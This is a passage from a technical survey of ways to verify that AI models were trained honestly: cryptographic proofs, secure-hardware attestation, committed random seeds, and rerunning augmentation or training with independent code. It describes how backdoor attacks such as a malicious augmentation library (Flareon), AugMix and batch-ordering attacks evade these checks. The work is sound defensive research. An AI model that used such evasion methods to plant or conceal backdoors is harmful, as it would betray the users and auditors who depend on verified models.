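A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For training, the statement is that a particular algorithm, run on data the trainer has committed to, produced the model. The verifier doesn't repeat the work and has to trust only the cryptography and the program that encodes the statement. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure can't stay secret, although the data can. Others can therefore at least read the declared augmentation code.

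Generating the proof is very slow because it has to cover every calculation in every step. For Kaizen, a 2024 system, Srivastava and colleagues cite 22 minutes per step for a network with 10 million weights and batches of 16 images. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per step, proving one epoch of CIFAR-10 would take 33 days, and proving a 350-epoch run would take about 31 years. Proofs are getting faster. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that needs less than a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If that speed carried over to the same 350-epoch run, the proof would take less than two weeks.

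Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by having the trainer prove the finished model's loss on test texts instead of proving how it was trained. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the texts. For the operations measured, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so a backdoored model passes unless the auditor's tests happen to include the trigger.

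### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The hardware signs a measurement, essentially a hash, of the software loaded at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a chain of certificates links the signature to the manufacturer. A client can then check that the expected software ran on genuine hardware.

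The client has to trust the manufacturer and the isolation. Srivastava and colleagues warn that all guarantees disappear if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one graphics card. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, the report from the graphics card identifies the card's firmware and driver. The measurement on the processor side therefore has to cover the training code, including every package that could replace an augmentation function. A measurement taken only at launch would miss any package that the program downloads later.

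Secure hardware can run models with little overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. These figures are for running finished models, so they don't establish the overhead for training. Many older graphics cards lack the protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the random numbers and the optimiser in a protected processor while an ordinary graphics card computes the gradients. The processor checks the gradients by recomputing a random sample. The augmentation code would also have to run in the protected processor to defend against Flareon. Large models need many machines at once, and *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how a model was made, leaves training across several protected machines to future work.

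### Why a declared malicious library passes

The table applies each method to the two cases. Its entries follow from how the methods work, since none of these papers tests Flareon.

| Method | Secret swap to Flareon | Malicious library, correctly declared |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Detected if a sampled segment differs by more than the tolerance | Passes |
| Memorisation test | Probably passes | Passes |
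| Exact rerun with rounding logs | Detected if an honest auditor reruns the training | Passes |
| Gradient comparison | Detected if a sampled gradient differs enough | Passes |
| Sketches and sampled reruns | Detected if the sample includes an altered update | Passes |
| Cryptographic proof of training | The trainer can't produce a valid proof | Passes |
| Cryptographic proof of a test result | Passes unless the test includes the trigger | Passes unless the test includes the trigger |
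| Secure hardware | Detected if the measurement covers the replaced code | Passes |

Rerunning a training step with the same augmentation library tests only whether the step is repeatable, and Flareon is as repeatable as honest augmentation. If the library's field for the dog class changes a pixel from 100 to 112 during training, a verifier who reruns the step with that library also gets 112, and then the same gradient and weights. An independent implementation of the declared crops and rotations would return 100, so the results would differ.

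Faithful records are still useful in this case, because if someone later discovers that a version of the library was malicious, its users can find every model trained with that version.

### Committing to random seeds

Choi and colleagues also restrict the trainer's choice of random numbers. They compute the seed from the data itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big).$$

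$H$ is a hash function, $\circ$ joins its inputs, and $r$ is a 32-bit number the trainer chooses, which lets them repeat an experiment with different seeds. A public generator turns the seed $s$ into the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated order, so a forger can't adjust the data to suit an order they already know.

This blocks most attacks that choose the batches. Shumailov and colleagues picked the best of 300 candidate batches for each malicious step. The probability that a random order puts such a batch at each of four given consecutive steps is $1/300^4$, or about one in 8.1 billion. The backdoor needed ten such steps, and the trainer has only 4.3 billion values of $r$ to try. Late in training, the trainer would also have to repeat the run up to that point for each attempt, because the best batch depends on the current weights.

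The same principle would stop the random-features backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues if a trusted generator drew the features from the committed seed. The AugMix attack would also fail if the verifier used independent code to derive the blending proportions from the seed, because the attacker finds proportions by searching for them rather than drawing them from the seed.

The trainer can still choose the number $r$ to get a convenient result. A public source could supply $r$ instead, after the trainer has published hashes of the code and data. The trainer would then also have to report abandoned runs, because restarting until the result is convenient is another way of choosing a seed.

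Committing to a random seed doesn't stop Flareon, because the augmentation code can derive its fixed fields from an honestly chosen public seed and plant the backdoor just as well.

### Rerunning the augmentation with independent code

Judging from how the attacks work, a verifier could look for the distortion directly by repeating only the augmentation step. The training code would log each random choice, such as "rotate by 12 degrees, then move 2 pixels left", and save a sample of the images it passes to the model. A separately written program would apply the logged changes to the original images and compare the results with the saved sample.

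With Flareon's default settings, the average distance of 1.65 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 8 steps per colour value on the 0–255 scale. Two programs without a backdoor should usually differ by less than this if they use the same rules for rounding, handling borders and interpolating between pixels. With different rules, a rotation alone could cause a difference that large and raise a false alarm, so both programs need to follow the same exact specification. The check takes little compute because it doesn't involve the model.

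Logging alone wouldn't expose AugMix, whose images match the recorded proportions. The verifier would also have to derive those proportions from a committed seed.

### Training the model twice

A more expensive option is to train a second model with independently written augmentation code and compare the two. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes a related method. A client has several cloud providers repeat randomly chosen parts of a run, then compares their weight updates. This can expose one dishonest provider, but if all the providers install the same malicious library, their updates will match.

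Comparing the two models' behaviour should be more informative than comparing their weights, which differ greatly between any independently trained models. The user could give both models the wrong-label test, in which held-out images pass through the suspect library with false labels. If the library distorts 80% of the images and the backdoor succeeds 95% of the time, the suspect model should give the supplied wrong label for about 76% of the images. The second model never learned the fields, so it should give that label only when it makes an ordinary mistake. These are predictions, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

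The comparison might also catch the generator attack, which passes the label-swapping test. The suspect model should classify the generator's triggered zeros as ones, while a model trained without that generator should classify them as zeros. The comparison would miss tampered loss code if both runs share it, because both models would learn the same backdoor and agree on triggered images.

The basic cost is one additional training run, plus the work of writing and maintaining a second library. Avoiding false alarms can cost much more. *PoTS* (2025), a method for auditing the training of language models step by step, takes its threshold from the spread of results in several honest runs. Suppose a user trains $r$ reference models with trusted code and raises an alarm only if the suspect model disagrees with the second model more than every reference model does. If the suspect model is in fact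 honest, it is equally likely to take any place in this ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is

$$\frac{1}{r+1} .$$

Four reference models give 20%, and 19 give 5%. Training 19 models is practical for a CIFAR-10 classifier but not for a model that takes months to train. A few reference models would be enough to reveal a gap as large as the one predicted for Flareon, but detecting a weaker attack might require many.

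The two libraries also have to be independent in practice. Both may call the same PyTorch function to interpolate between pixels, and a malicious startup file installed in both environments could replace that function.
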